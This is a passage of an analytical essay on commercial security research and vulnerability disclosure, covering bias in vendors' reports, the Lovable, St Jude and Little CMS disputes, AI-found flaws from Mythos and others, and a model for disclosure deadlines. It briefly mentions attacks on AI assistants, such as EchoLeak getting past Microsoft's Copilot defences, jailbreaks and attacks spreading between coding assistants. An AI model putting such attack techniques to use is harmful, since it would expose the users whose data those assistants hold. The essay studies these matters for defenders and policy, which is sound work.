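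The 13% figure doesn't prove bias by itself, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society, and the true share could also be 13%. The evidence on APT28, a group of hackers that the US government has linked to Russian military intelligence, is better. Of 57 commercial reports on the group, 15 mentioned its attacks on civil society and two concentrated on them. But in one APT28 campaign that the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto investigated, civil society made up 21% of the targets, nearly as many as governments. In another, the security firm SecureWorks put the share at 36%. A reader who relied on the typical commercial report would have thought that APT28 was interested almost entirely in governments, armies and large companies.

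Maschmeyer and colleagues described their statistics only as a test that their theory could have failed, which is weaker than showing that profit caused the pattern. Firms may see more attacks on paying customers because those customers run their software. This would leave the same gap in the public record even if no one chose stories for their marketing value. The independent centres are also slanted, since many exist to study threats to civil society. Maschmeyer's co-author Deibert runs one of them, the Citizen Lab, whose reports were part of the comparison. The researchers acknowledged that independent reporting is no more representative than commercial reporting.

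Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison of commercial and independent disclosures of flaws in AI products. Many CVE records and vendors' advisories credit the finder, so a researcher could sort the finders by employer, then compare which products they examined, how long they waited to publish and how much detail they gave. The study of hacking reports gives good reason to expect gaps, but we can't tell from it how large they are for AI products. The gaps are most likely to involve products whose users have little money, and flaws that no existing security product would prevent.

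### A rival and a short seller

Companies can profit from a flaw in someone else's product without selling protection against it. Lovable makes a tool that builds websites and applications from plain-language descriptions, and Replit sells a competing tool. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked at Replit, found that some applications made with Lovable let strangers read their users' data. He and a colleague checked 1,645 Lovable applications and found the problem in 170.

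Palmer reported the flaw to Lovable on 21 March. Lovable added a security check in April, but it checked only whether rules limiting access to the data existed, not whether they worked. Palmer published on 29 May, 45 days after his second warning. Lovable admitted that its security was not yet where it wanted it to be. It also disputed the CVE, arguing that customers are responsible for protecting the data in their own applications.

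Replit stood to gain if worried customers switched from Lovable, but Palmer's conduct was close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, and an engineer at another company had publicised the same weakness in April. The effect of Replit's interest is clearer in the scan's scope than in the timing, because the scan covered only Lovable's applications. Customers therefore couldn't use it to judge whether Replit or any other competitor was safer. A comparison of several tools would have been more useful to people choosing one, but an employee of one of the competitors would have had a conflict of interest in making it. Amazon's report on Fable 5 raised a similar difficulty, because Amazon had invested in Anthropic and also sold AI models.

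A clear conflict of interest arose in a case involving medical devices, not AI products. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in pacemakers and defibrillators made by St Jude Medical, and in the home transmitters that communicate with them. Instead of telling St Jude, MedSec took the findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, and agreed to take a share of the profit from trading on them. Muddy Waters sold St Jude's shares short, which is a bet that the price will fall, and published a report on 25 August. The shares fell about 5% that day, compared with the average loss of 0.6% that Telang and Wattal had found after announcements of software flaws.

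MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, argued that St Jude had neglected security for years and would have hidden the problem if she had reported it privately. Muddy Waters left the most dangerous technical details out of its report. St Jude denied the claims and sued. Researchers at the University of Michigan also questioned one of the demonstrations, because the supposed signs of a crash could appear on a device working normally.

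Part of what MedSec reported was true and important, regardless of what the firm earned from it. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that St Jude's transmitters had flaws that an attacker could use to interfere with a patient's implant, and St Jude released a fix the same day. The regulator knew of no patient who had been harmed.

The arrangement was even worse for patients than ordinary marketing. A security firm that wants customers needs to look responsible, and most vendors fix a flaw before the article appears. A short seller makes money only if the news surprises investors, and makes more if the news is more alarming, so a private warning could ruin the trade. Patients learned about the flaws more than four months before a fix existed, and they couldn't easily replace an implant.

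### When the finder sells the AI model

AI companies now publish flaws that their models have found in other people's software. These reports can help the software's users, and they also show customers what the models can do.

The most prominent example is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's name for its restricted release of the Mythos model in April 2026. Anthropic said that a general release would be too dangerous and that defenders needed a head start. The roughly 50 organisations with access included Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. The announcement described thousands of flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Mythos had also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model.

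*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by Bruce Schneier and David Lie (Schneier on Security), called Anthropic's published results for its Mythos model "a highlight reel". Security contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of the 198 cases they reviewed. But Anthropic had not said how often Mythos reported flaws that didn't exist, so readers couldn't tell whether it would save a security team time or overwhelm it with false alarms. The firm Aisle had also reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, public models. That weakened the suggestion that only Mythos could find them, though checking a known flaw is easier than discovering it.

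Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, and there is a good argument for that view. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding its most capable model from most customers, and early access let the makers of widely used software fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. But announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is, so the announcement was excellent publicity whether or not Anthropic intended it to be. Anthropic may well have wanted both to act responsibly and to gain publicity, and the public evidence can't separate the two motives.

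OpenAI openly uses such findings to market its products. One of its product pages lists, under the heading "Real-world impact", two previously unknown flaws that its researchers found with a model called Daybreak Red. Both were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. In August, OpenAI announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that it was expanding a programme that gives security companies access to these models. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI launches Project Glasswing rival, Daybreak* (2026) treated the programme as competition for Anthropic. Pipeline's copy of the announcement ends by inviting readers to "speak with our sales team".

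The flaws in these reports are probably real, because the maintainers of the affected software can check them. But like security firms, a company that reports only its model's successes leaves out the failures and costs, which a buyer would need to know. Schneier and Lie proposed independent audits and requiring companies to publish overall performance figures, including false alarms.

### The case for research that publicity pays for

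Somebody has to pay for searches that find nothing. Suppose a search costs c and turns up a serious flaw with probability q. A firm that relies on bounties breaks even only if the average bounty b is large enough that

q × b ≥ c

If a hypothetical search costs $20,000 and one in ten succeeds, the average bounty would have to be $200,000 to break even, which is more than OpenAI's new maximum. Hacktron's actual bounty probably didn't cover its costs either, since $6,500 is less than $2,200 for each of the three researchers, who had begun studying AI companies months earlier. Firms make up the difference through publicity. As AI makes searches cheaper, bounties will cover the cost of more of them, though probably the easier ones.

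Google pays for Project Zero, and universities and charities support some independent research, but security firms produced 90% of the public reports in the collection that Maschmeyer and colleagues studied. Without the firms' reports, the public would have known about only a small fraction of those attacks. Maschmeyer and colleagues accepted that commercial reports are a public good in the sense that scholars, defenders and potential victims can all use them without paying.

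A finding can also benefit many people besides the firm's customers. Hacktron's work led Discourse to fix its forum software for everyone and to isolate the part that processes images. Because Aim had published the details of the EchoLeak attack, independent researchers Reddy and Gujral could write an academic case study, *EchoLeak*, of how it got past several of Microsoft's defences in turn.

A firm's motive has no bearing on whether a flaw exists. Microsoft could test EchoLeak, and the Food and Drug Administration could examine St Jude's transmitters, regardless of who would profit. Vendors also have money at stake, so dismissing a firm's report because of its financial interest would mean dismissing the vendor's denial too. Motive matters more for claims about how many people are at risk or how likely an attack is, because these are harder to check for exaggeration.

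Selection can make a collection of reports misleading even when every report is accurate. A company that read only commercial research might conclude that Copilot is the least safe assistant on the market, when more firms may simply have tested it. Discouraging firms from publishing would reduce scrutiny of Copilot without increasing scrutiny of neglected products. Someone without a product to sell would have to pay for the missing work. Schneier and Lie suggested funding access to the strongest models for academics and civil-society researchers, who could then examine medical devices, regional banking software and other systems that attract few security firms.

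## How far can a flaw report be trusted when its author sells protection?

A typical report claims that a flaw exists, that it is severe, and that many people are exposed to it. Commercial motives distort the first claim least, because a firm that invented a flaw would soon look foolish. Severity leaves more room for exaggeration, since it depends on what the firm assumes about the attacker and the victim. The number of people exposed leaves the most room, because it is often an estimate and firms rarely face consequences for setting it too high. In its research on the Model Context Protocol, OX Security confirmed 7,374 vulnerable servers, but the headline number was 200,000.

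Reviews of findings from Anthropic's Mythos model provide some figures for the first two claims. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that Anthropic or outside security firms reviewed 1,752 findings initially rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (91%) were real flaws, but only 1,094 (62%) kept a high or critical rating. The initial ratings presumably came from the model rather than a marketing department, so these figures don't measure commercial bias. They do suggest that it is harder to judge how severe a flaw is than whether it exists, even when nobody is trying to exaggerate.

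### What confirms a claim

The best evidence that a flaw exists is that someone other than the finder has reproduced it. Anthropic (2026) had six security firms do this for flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. Anthropic calls this figure only a proxy for impact, because it includes flaws that other people had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix. The percentage excludes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them. Those make up well over half of everything it has reported.

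A vendor's confirmation is also strong evidence, and its denial weaker evidence, because the vendor would usually prefer that the flaw not exist. Cursor, for example, maintained that Mindgard's report was out of scope but still changed its editor.

The organisation that issues a CVE doesn't have to reproduce the flaw first, so a CVE doesn't prove that the flaw is real. The lack of a CVE doesn't mean that a product is safe, either. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* counted 265 published flaws in OpenClaw, an AI agent, over 69 days in early 2026. A website that tracked OpenClaw's CVEs showed none from 7 to 18 February, although people had published flaws on each of the last seven days of that period.

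The main question about exposure is whether the firm counted vulnerable systems or estimated them. A product's total number of users is only an upper limit on how many are exposed. Mindgard cited Cursor's seven million users, but the flaw it reported affected only those on Windows.

Evidence of real attacks, such as Sysdig's honeypot records, is stronger than any prediction about what attackers might do. But even experts can mistake a demonstration for an attack. The security company ESET thought it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware in criminal use, but the software was a prototype by university researchers, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*.

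### One flaw, scored from 4.0 to 9.1

Little CMS is a free library that other programs use to handle colour in images and documents. In *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026), its maintainer complained about people who point an AI agent at popular projects and publish dramatic reports to collect credit. His main example was the flaw CVE-2026-41254, which he called impossible to exploit. He wrote that, at worst, it made some programs stop with an error, and that the finder had copied it from his public fix.

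Agarwal (2026), who found the flaw, gives a different account in *A 992-Byte PDF That Crashes Poppler*. Agarwal agreed that the maintainer had corrected the code in February and March and had credited two other people. But no released version contained the correction, and the notes on it didn't mention security. Linux distributions don't usually pick up an unreleased fix that has no CVE, and recent Little CMS releases had come about 4 to 14 months apart. Agarwal reported the flaw privately on 13 April 2026. The maintainer closed the report without a reply, and Agarwal published on the 17th. Four days is a very short embargo, but a longer one would have hidden little because the fix had been public for weeks.

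Later events mostly support Agarwal. He reported on the oss-security list that Little CMS released a fixed version a week after he published. Debian's *CVE-2026-41254* lists several security advisories, and Red Hat's *Bug 2459420 (CVE-2026-41254)* (2026) shows that the company shipped fixes in July and August. Users evidently did not have the fix when the maintainer considered the matter closed.

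The maintainer was right that the flaw had not led to known attacks. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-41254* (2026) reproduces a CISA assessment that lists no exploitation. But "impossible to exploit" is too strong, because Agarwal crashed several PDF programs on an ordinary Ubuntu system. A crash is only a nuisance on a laptop, but it can matter on a server that processes files from strangers.

MITRE, a non-profit, issued the CVE three days after Agarwal asked for it. He wrote that the evidence he had sent was much weaker than what he later published. The first severity score was 4.0 out of 10, and OSV's *CVE-2026-41254* (2026) still showed that score in July. The US National Vulnerability Database had raised its own score to 7.5 by 23 April, according to a comment Agarwal left on Red Hat's page. Red Hat rated the flaw medium. Agarwal himself had suggested five scores for different situations.

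| Source of the score | Score | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Original CVE record | 4.0 (medium) | The attacker needs local access, and the attack is difficult |
| Agarwal's lowest | 5.5 (medium) | The attacker needs local access and a user's help, but the attack is easy |
| National Vulnerability Database | 7.5 (high) | The attacker can crash a program over a network without a user's help |
| Agarwal's highest | 9.1 (critical) | The attacker can also read data from memory |

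Agarwal could read anything from memory only after switching off a standard protection, and even then the result was blurred. The published scores included both 9.1 and 4.0, so someone could quote the higher one to get a headline or the lower one to avoid work. Agarwal put the conditions next to each score and listed the programs that had not crashed. Whether or not he wanted credit, those details are better reasons to trust his report than any of the scores.

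Inflated scores also cause practical problems. Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, has described security scanners that raise an alarm whenever they find a CVE above a certain score. Some users have deleted parts of their operating system to silence the alarms, and others have contracts that require them to address each one within a set number of days.

### The 80% ransomware figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, was badly wrong in stating that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. Two of the four authors were at MIT Sloan's cybersecurity programme. The other two worked for Safe Security, which markets an AI-driven system for measuring companies' cyber risk.

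The paper reached its figure of 80.83% by listing eight criminal groups as users of AI, adding up all of their attacks (2,272), and dividing by 2,811, which it described as the total number of recorded attacks. An attack therefore counted as AI-driven if the group behind it had supposedly used AI for anything at all.

The total is also suspect. A later table in the paper lists ten "AI associated" groups, and their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. If the total came from that table, it excludes every other ransomware group. The 80.83% would then be eight groups' share of the attacks by those ten, and could not be applied to ransomware in general.

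The evidence that the groups used AI was poor too. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, found that the paper didn't define an AI-enabled attack and cited CISA advisories that never mention AI. Socket, which published Gooding's article on its website, also sells security products, but anyone can read the advisories to check whether they mention AI. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, said the claim about them was untrue.

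The paper stayed online for more than six months. In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) assured readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from comprehensive data. Beaumont's criticism spread at the end of October, and MIT had taken the paper down by the 31st. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), a note in its place said the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel said the paper's main points were that criminals' use of AI was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. That may well be true, but it is a far weaker claim than the paper's subtitle, *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*.

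Safe Security had an obvious interest in the result, since the paper urged companies to adopt AI for managing cyber risk, but careless counting alone could have produced the number. MIT's name probably did more to spread the claim than the company's. Many readers would have taken the paper for independent academic work, but companies pay to take part in the MIT programme, and a working paper may not have been peer reviewed.

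### What bad reports cost maintainers

A false report costs its author almost nothing if an AI wrote it, but a maintainer still has to read it. If checking a report takes h hours and a share v of reports are valid, a maintainer spends

h / v

hours for each real flaw. With invented but plausible numbers, at three hours a report, that is 60 hours when one report in 20 is valid and just over three when nine in ten are.

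In a talk covered by LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg described how curl's maintainers had tried to reduce false reports. He first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He thought reporters labelled everything critical hoping for a large reward, and in January 2026 curl stopped paying bounties.

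Refusing all AI-assisted reports would have been a mistake. By the time the bounty ended, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good ones that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Stenberg (2026) then wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that "high quality chaos" had replaced the junk from about March. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after money, but AI models were also improving, and the timing fits both explanations.

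Reports to curl used to fail because the flaw didn't exist, but many now describe a real flaw that hardly matters. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reviewed 45 findings from an AI scanning project and accepted that 41 identified real problems. Most were theoretical, and he called their severity trivial. He had joined the project willingly but was thinking about leaving if this continued.

The maintainer of Little CMS tested whether people checked their flaw reports before sending them to him. He added a comment to safe code suggesting it might contain a flaw. Within days people were sending him urgent reports with no steps to reproduce the problem, and most never answered his replies. He didn't say how many reports he got, so this is only an anecdote, but it is hard to see how anyone who had tested the code could have sent one.

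Junk reports hurt careful finders too. James, the Gentoo developer, pointed out that by the end of April the Little CMS project was telling people to contact its maintainer directly because he deleted security advisories without reading them. The maintainer was already complaining about AI-written spam a week before Agarwal's report arrived, which probably explains why he closed it without a reply. A finder who gets no reply has more reason to publish, so junk reports can lead to early disclosure of real flaws.

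Valid reports can also arrive faster than maintainers can handle them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, or about 12%.

### Names and logos

A memorable name can make a flaw seem severe before anyone has assessed it. When the security firm CrowdStrike announced a flaw called Venom in 2015, Fortune claimed in a headline that it "shatters cloud security". Much of the alarm faded as more experts examined the flaw, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What the security industry can learn from the World Health Organization*.

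Leigh Metcalf of CERT/CC argued that people who find flaws often give them sensational names to get attention. Infosecurity Magazine's *CERT/CC Aims to Tackle FUD with New CVE-Naming Bot* quotes her warning that "Not every named vulnerability is a severe vulnerability".

Vulnonym, her team's automatic Twitter account for neutral names, converted each CVE number into a unique pair of numbers, which it used to pick an adjective and a noun from Wiktionary lists. SecurityWeek mentioned a high-risk flaw in Chrome for Android that the account had named Brisk Squirt. Ctrl.blog's *The entirely predictable problems with the Vulnonym naming scheme* objected that random pairs could also be sensational or suggestive. CERT/CC could remove offensive words, but it could not make journalists use the names. Firms still choose their own, as Varonis did with CoSnitch. A reader can safely take a name as a sign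 that someone wanted attention for the flaw, but needs other evidence to judge its severity.

### The opposite mistake

In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, the research and advisory company Forrester argues against ignoring everything companies publish about security, even after many inflated claims. Forrester is discussing a slightly different kind of report, in which AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI describe how criminals misuse their products. It grants that these reports are marketing. But only the AI companies can see this activity, so security teams that dismiss the reports lose information they can't get anywhere else.

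Security vendors' reports are worth reading when they contain data that only the vendor has, but that also makes them hard to check. A claim about a flaw in Copilot is easier to check because Microsoft can test it. The more a report depends on private data, the more cautiously readers should treat its numbers, even if they act on its advice.

Forrester also recommends using the reports as "ammo" to win larger security budgets and protect jobs. So the people who buy protection can gain from an alarming report too, which may be one reason so few of them challenged the ransomware figure.

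Vendors have the opposite interest, because calling a flaw minor spares them urgent work and bad press. Forrester observes that even security companies seldom admit to flaws in their own products until forced to. Unpaid maintainers may also want to avoid the work. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-1FT5E1XF · lcms* records another flaw in Little CMS, which Claude and an outside security firm rated high and the maintainer rated low. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, Anthropic usually defers to the maintainer on severity, and it lists the flaw as low. This is a sensible default because maintainers know best how people use their software, but a company that installs only high-severity fixes would skip this one.

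### Questions to ask about a report

The same few questions work for most reports. Here they are applied to Anthropic's claim, in its April 2026 announcement of Mythos, that the model had already found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities".

1. **Has anyone else reproduced the flaw?** In April readers had little to go on. VulnCheck found it odd that Anthropic's research publicly mentioned only one CVE discovered by Mythos. By November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws found by Mythos and other Claude models, although Anthropic had engaged those firms itself.
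2. **Who rated the severity, and what did they assume?** In the review that eWeek reported, 62% of the findings with high ratings kept them. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed about 3,200 such findings for 2,000 to hold up. It may have had them, but nobody outside could tell in April.
3. **Did the author count the people exposed, or estimate them?** Anthropic did neither. It counted flaws, and a flaw in a little-used library counts as much as one in Linux. It also warns that a released patch doesn't mean users have installed it.
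4. **Has anyone used the flaw in an attack?** The April claim didn't depend on attacks. VulnCheck's later count, which also covered other companies' tools, found that attackers had used very few of the flaws discovered with AI.
5. **What does the author sell, and what would a false claim cost?** Anthropic sells access to its models, so a large number is good publicity. But it now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding before it reveals the details, and readers can later check that the two match. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the entry stays on the public list, marked as withdrawn.

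## How should help to attackers be weighed against pressure on vendors?

Publishing an accurate report can still leave users worse off. Publishing a flaw usually leads to more attacks. It may also protect users sooner, because the vendor hurries to fix it and some users take precautions as soon as they read about it. A finder can use simple arithmetic to estimate the largest increase in attacks that these benefits would outweigh.

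### A simple model

Suppose that nobody publishes the flaw. Attackers carry out a0 successful attacks a month, and T0 months pass before users have protection. The total harm is

a0 × T0

If the finder publishes, the attack rate changes to a1 and the time to T1. A share m of users also protect themselves at once, for example by switching off the affected feature, so attackers can harm only the rest. The total harm is then

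a1 × T1 × (1 − m)

Publication reduces harm when the second total is smaller than the first, which means

a1/a0 < T0 / (T1 × (1 − m))

The left side is the number of times attacks multiply. The right side is a limit, and if attacks multiply by more than that, publication does more harm than good. The damage from each attack appears in both totals, so it cancels out. (This assumes that a secret attack does as much damage as a public one. A spy who has a flaw to himself may choose more valuable victims.)

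The hardest number to estimate is a0, because it depends partly on the chance that no attacker ever finds the flaw. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of finding it on their own and, if they did, would use it in secret at a tenth of the rate that would follow publication. Publication would then multiply expected attacks by 100. If both figures were 50%, it would multiply them by only four. The dispute over rediscovery is mostly about which example is more realistic.

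Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a related conclusion from a game between vendors, users and a hacker, in which a vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update. Disclosure can be the best policy only if searching for new flaws takes the hacker little effort. Such a hacker would attack anyway, so a0 is already high. AI makes searching easier, which strengthens the case for disclosure, but it also makes published details easier to use, which raises a1. The ratio between a0 and a1 could therefore move either way.

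### Three cases

These cases use invented numbers, and in each one 30% of users protect themselves at once (m = 0.3).

| Case | T0 | T1 | Limit on the increase in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor ignores the report | 12 months | 0.5 months | About 34 times |
| The vendor is about to fix the flaw | 1 month | 0.5 months | About 2.9 times |
| No fix exists | Same as T1 | Same as T0 | About 1.4 times |

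When a vendor ignores the report, publication shortens users' exposure from a year to two weeks, so they can come out ahead even if attacks become 30 times as frequent. They would be worse off in the example where publication multiplied attacks by 100, and some of the increases that Bilge and Dumitras measured were far larger.

If the vendor is about to release a fix, publication saves users only two weeks of waiting, and a threefold increase in attacks is enough to cancel the benefit. From outside, this vendor can look the same as one that is ignoring the report, because neither replies. A finder who thought the two equally likely would expect an average wait of six and a half months, and it would then take about a 19-fold increase in attacks to cancel the benefit. It would be better, though, to find out which kind of vendor it is. A last message giving a publication date delays publication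 by about a week and may reveal that a fix is nearly ready. Testing the latest version also helps, but Mindgard had not done this when it published the Cursor flaw.

If no fix exists, the exposure times cancel and the limit is 1/(1 − m), where m is the share of users who can and will protect themselves. If that share is 30%, the limit is about 1.4, so a warning that increased attacks by a fifth would still help users, but a full explanation that doubled attacks would hurt them. If 80% of users disconnected their email from a vulnerable assistant, the limit would rise to five.

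### When does the clock stop?

For a hosted product, T ends when the vendor repairs its servers. For a self-hosted product, it runs until users install the fix, because they are unprotected until then. Natalie Silvanovich of Google's Project Zero describes the steps from report to working fix in *How to fix a bug in a fix* (2026). The vendor has to check the report, write a patch and test it, and sometimes another company has to approve the update. Users then have to receive and install it, and some must restart their systems before it takes effect.

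Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, represent the last stages with a simple formula. No user has protection until the vendor releases the patch. After that, the protected share is

min(1, ρ × time since release)

where ρ is the rate at which users install it. If it takes two months for everyone to install the patch, the average user is exposed for one month after release. Adding that month to both T0 and T1 lowers the limit from 34 to about 12 for the vendor that ignores the report, and from 2.9 to 1.9 for the vendor about to fix the flaw. Publication may make the vendor write the patch sooner, but users still have to install it.

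Those lower limits assume that attacks stay at the quiet rate after the patch appears. Attacks often rise, however, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, as SiCk did with Dirty Frag. In *Policy and Disclosure: 2026 Edition*, Silvanovich (2026) treats the delay between a patch and a working exploit as zero, which she calls a reasonable though imperfect assumption. If she is right, a finder who waits and publishes alongside the patch causes the same wave of attacks while users install it as one who publishes now. The wave then cancels out of the comparison, which restores the original limits of 34 and 2.9. Users suffer the wave either way, and only faster installation makes it smaller.

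### The best deadline

Most finders can tell the vendor that they will publish on a certain date, instead of publishing immediately or never. Arora, Telang and Xu used their 2008 model of vendor delay to work out what that date should be. The model assumes that a vendor bears only part of its users' losses. In it, a coordinator acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, announces a deadline, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch.

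An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Users lose one unit a month while the flaw is secret and nine units a month once it is public. The vendor bears a ninth of their losses. Hurrying is expensive, so a patch finished after t months costs the vendor 4/t units. The vendor chooses the t that minimises

4/t + (users' losses)/9

| When the coordinator publishes | When the vendor releases the patch | Users' losses by then |
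|---|---|---|
| Never | Month 6 | 6 |
| After 3 months | Month 3 | 3 |
| After 2 months | Month 2 | 2 |
| After 1 month | Month 2 | 10 |
| At once | Month 2 | 18 |

With no deadline, the vendor takes six months to release a patch because working slowly saves it money and it bears little of its users' losses. Publication raises the vendor's share of those losses to one unit a month, which after the second month is more than it saves by waiting. With a two-month deadline, the vendor therefore patches just before publication. The threat of publication does the most good in cases like this, where the coordinator doesn't have to carry it out. A one-month deadline doesn't produce the patch any sooner, and users spend the second month exposed to public attacks.

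Arora, Telang and Xu also found, without relying on particular numbers, that the best deadline is shorter than vendors would like but usually longer than zero. When workarounds are possible, the coordinator can set a shorter deadline because fewer users depend on the patch. But workarounds can also raise the total cost, since users who can't use them face public attacks for longer.

In this model, the vendor reads the report and weighs its costs, but Cursor lost track of Mindgard's report. If nobody reads the message that sets a deadline, the deadline has no effect until it passes. Publishing the flaw then may at least get the attention of someone who can fix it.

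### Shorter deadlines from 2027

In November 2026 two prominent finders of security flaws, Project Zero and Anthropic, decided that 90 days was too long to give vendors before disclosure. Project Zero will publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has released a fix. The period is 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. The team no longer allows up to 30 more days for users to install a patch. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a deadline of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for all others, starting with flaws the company reports on or after 1 January 2027.

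Project Zero and Anthropic both argue that AI has made rediscovery more likely. Landolt and colleagues add that a deadline works only under three conditions. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before attackers find it, and users must install the patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit. They argue that AI is weakening all three conditions. They are probably right about the direction of change, but neither Project Zero nor Anthropic published figures showing why the new limit should be 30 days rather than, say, 50. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery but doesn't give a rate.

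Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They warned that shortening the deadline abruptly would expose users while vendors were still improving their processes, so it will shorten in steps. Some also feared that vendors would stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. That would be even worse than the outcome in the example's one-month row, where the vendor misses the deadline but still hurries.

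Vendors also expected engineers to put bugs with a public deadline ahead of more serious ones without a deadline. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) models a company's unfixed flaws as a queue. If useful reports arrive faster than the company can deal with them, the queue keeps growing and staff get worse at picking out the urgent ones. Suppose a vendor can fix ten flaws a month and receives twelve reports. Publicity can move one flaw to the front, but the vendor still fixes only ten. The simple model would count the shorter T1 for that flaw as a benefit but leave out the longer wait for another. A vendor in this position needs more engineers or better automated repair, and publicity helps only if it persuades the vendor to pay for them.

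Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether the deadline should depend on severity. Silvanovich argues that attackers are no more likely to discover a severe flaw than a minor one, so Project Zero gives both the same deadline. That fits the simple model, in which the damage from each attack cancels out. But when a vendor has more reports than it can handle, it should fix severe flaws first, and Anthropic's shorter deadline for them gives engineers a reason to do so.

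They also disagree about when to share technical details after a patch is out. Anthropic will wait 30 days, down from 45, before sharing them in full. Silvanovich considers such a delay worse than useless because it can create a false sense of secrecy. Her argument is strong for open-source software and for skilled attackers. The delay may still slow people who can copy an exploit but couldn't work one out from a patch, even with an AI model's help, though nobody knows how many such people remain.

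Both policies have a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using. In the model's terms, a0 is already high in these cases, so publication gives attackers less extra help. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also allows exceptions when waiting would prevent very widespread harm, and the team has granted five in 12 years. Anthropic is more flexible and will negotiate a longer period for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

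### Swire's conditions

Arora, Telang and Xu asked when to publish, whereas the law professor Peter Swire asked whether disclosure helps at all (*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, 2004). He wondered why computer experts distrust secrecy while military planners depend on it, and he thought both could be right in their own circumstances.

Swire sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The open-source community's preference for openness makes sense when disclosure mainly helps defenders, and the military's preference for secrecy makes sense when it mainly helps attackers. When disclosure helps both a great deal, he recommended considering controlled information sharing. When it helps neither much, the information might as well be public. In the simple model, help to attackers raises a1, while help to defenders shortens T1 or raises m.

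He attributed the difference between the two fields mostly to how often an attacker can try. A hidden trap may surprise an army once, but a hacker can test a firewall or a copy of a program thousands of times and learn from each failure, so the defender's secrets don't last. Disclosure also helps defenders more when the product has many outside users, when nobody can warn them without also alerting attackers, and when nobody can order them to install a fix.

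Langflow met all of those conditions. Its maintainers had no list of everyone who ran the software and could not update it for them, so they had to announce the flaw publicly. With a hosted chatbot, anyone with an account can easily try attacks, which makes secrecy less useful. But the vendor can repair the product for every user without telling anyone, so disclosure adds less protection.

Swire defended his argument on the Full Disclosure mailing list against Dave Aitel, a security researcher who held that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Aitel (2004), *Security & Obscurity*, preserves Swire's reply that this isn't always true of software running on someone else's system. Both points partly apply to hosted AI products. Attackers can try thousands of prompts, but the vendor can record their attempts, close their accounts and change the safeguards during the attack.

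Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, praised Swire's paper but thought that estimating how much attackers learn from each attempt was harder than Swire allowed. People who underestimate this will think an attack is still weeks away. He also pointed out that nobody knows how well information circulates among criminals. The same objection applies to a0. Swire answered that if attackers need only part of the information to work out the rest, there is less reason for secrecy. That is true if they already have the necessary part, but if they don't, even a vague public warning might supply it.

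### What the arithmetic leaves out

The simple model counts attacks on one flaw in one product. Publication can also have indirect effects, such as changing how vendors and researchers later behave.

Some harm can't be undone, which is usually a reason to wait or hold back details. A finder who waits can still publish later, but nobody can withdraw a jailbreak once people have copied it. Suppose publication adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster as harmful as 10,000 months of ordinary attacks. On average, that equals ten months of attacks, almost as much as the year of exposure in the case of the vendor that ignores the report. The case for holding back is clear for a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon. It is less clear for an ordinary bug, because silence can also allow permanent harm, such as attackers secretly stealing medical records for a year.

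If a technique works on other products, publication exposes people whose vendors have had no warning. The finder should include these people when estimating the harm from publication, but will rarely know how many there are. Publication also alerts the other vendors, but attackers can move faster than a company that has just learned of the problem from the news. Techniques that work on several products are well documented, most clearly in OX Security's work on MCP and in the attacks that spread from one coding assistant to another. But nobody has measured how many attacks on other products follow from a typical publication.

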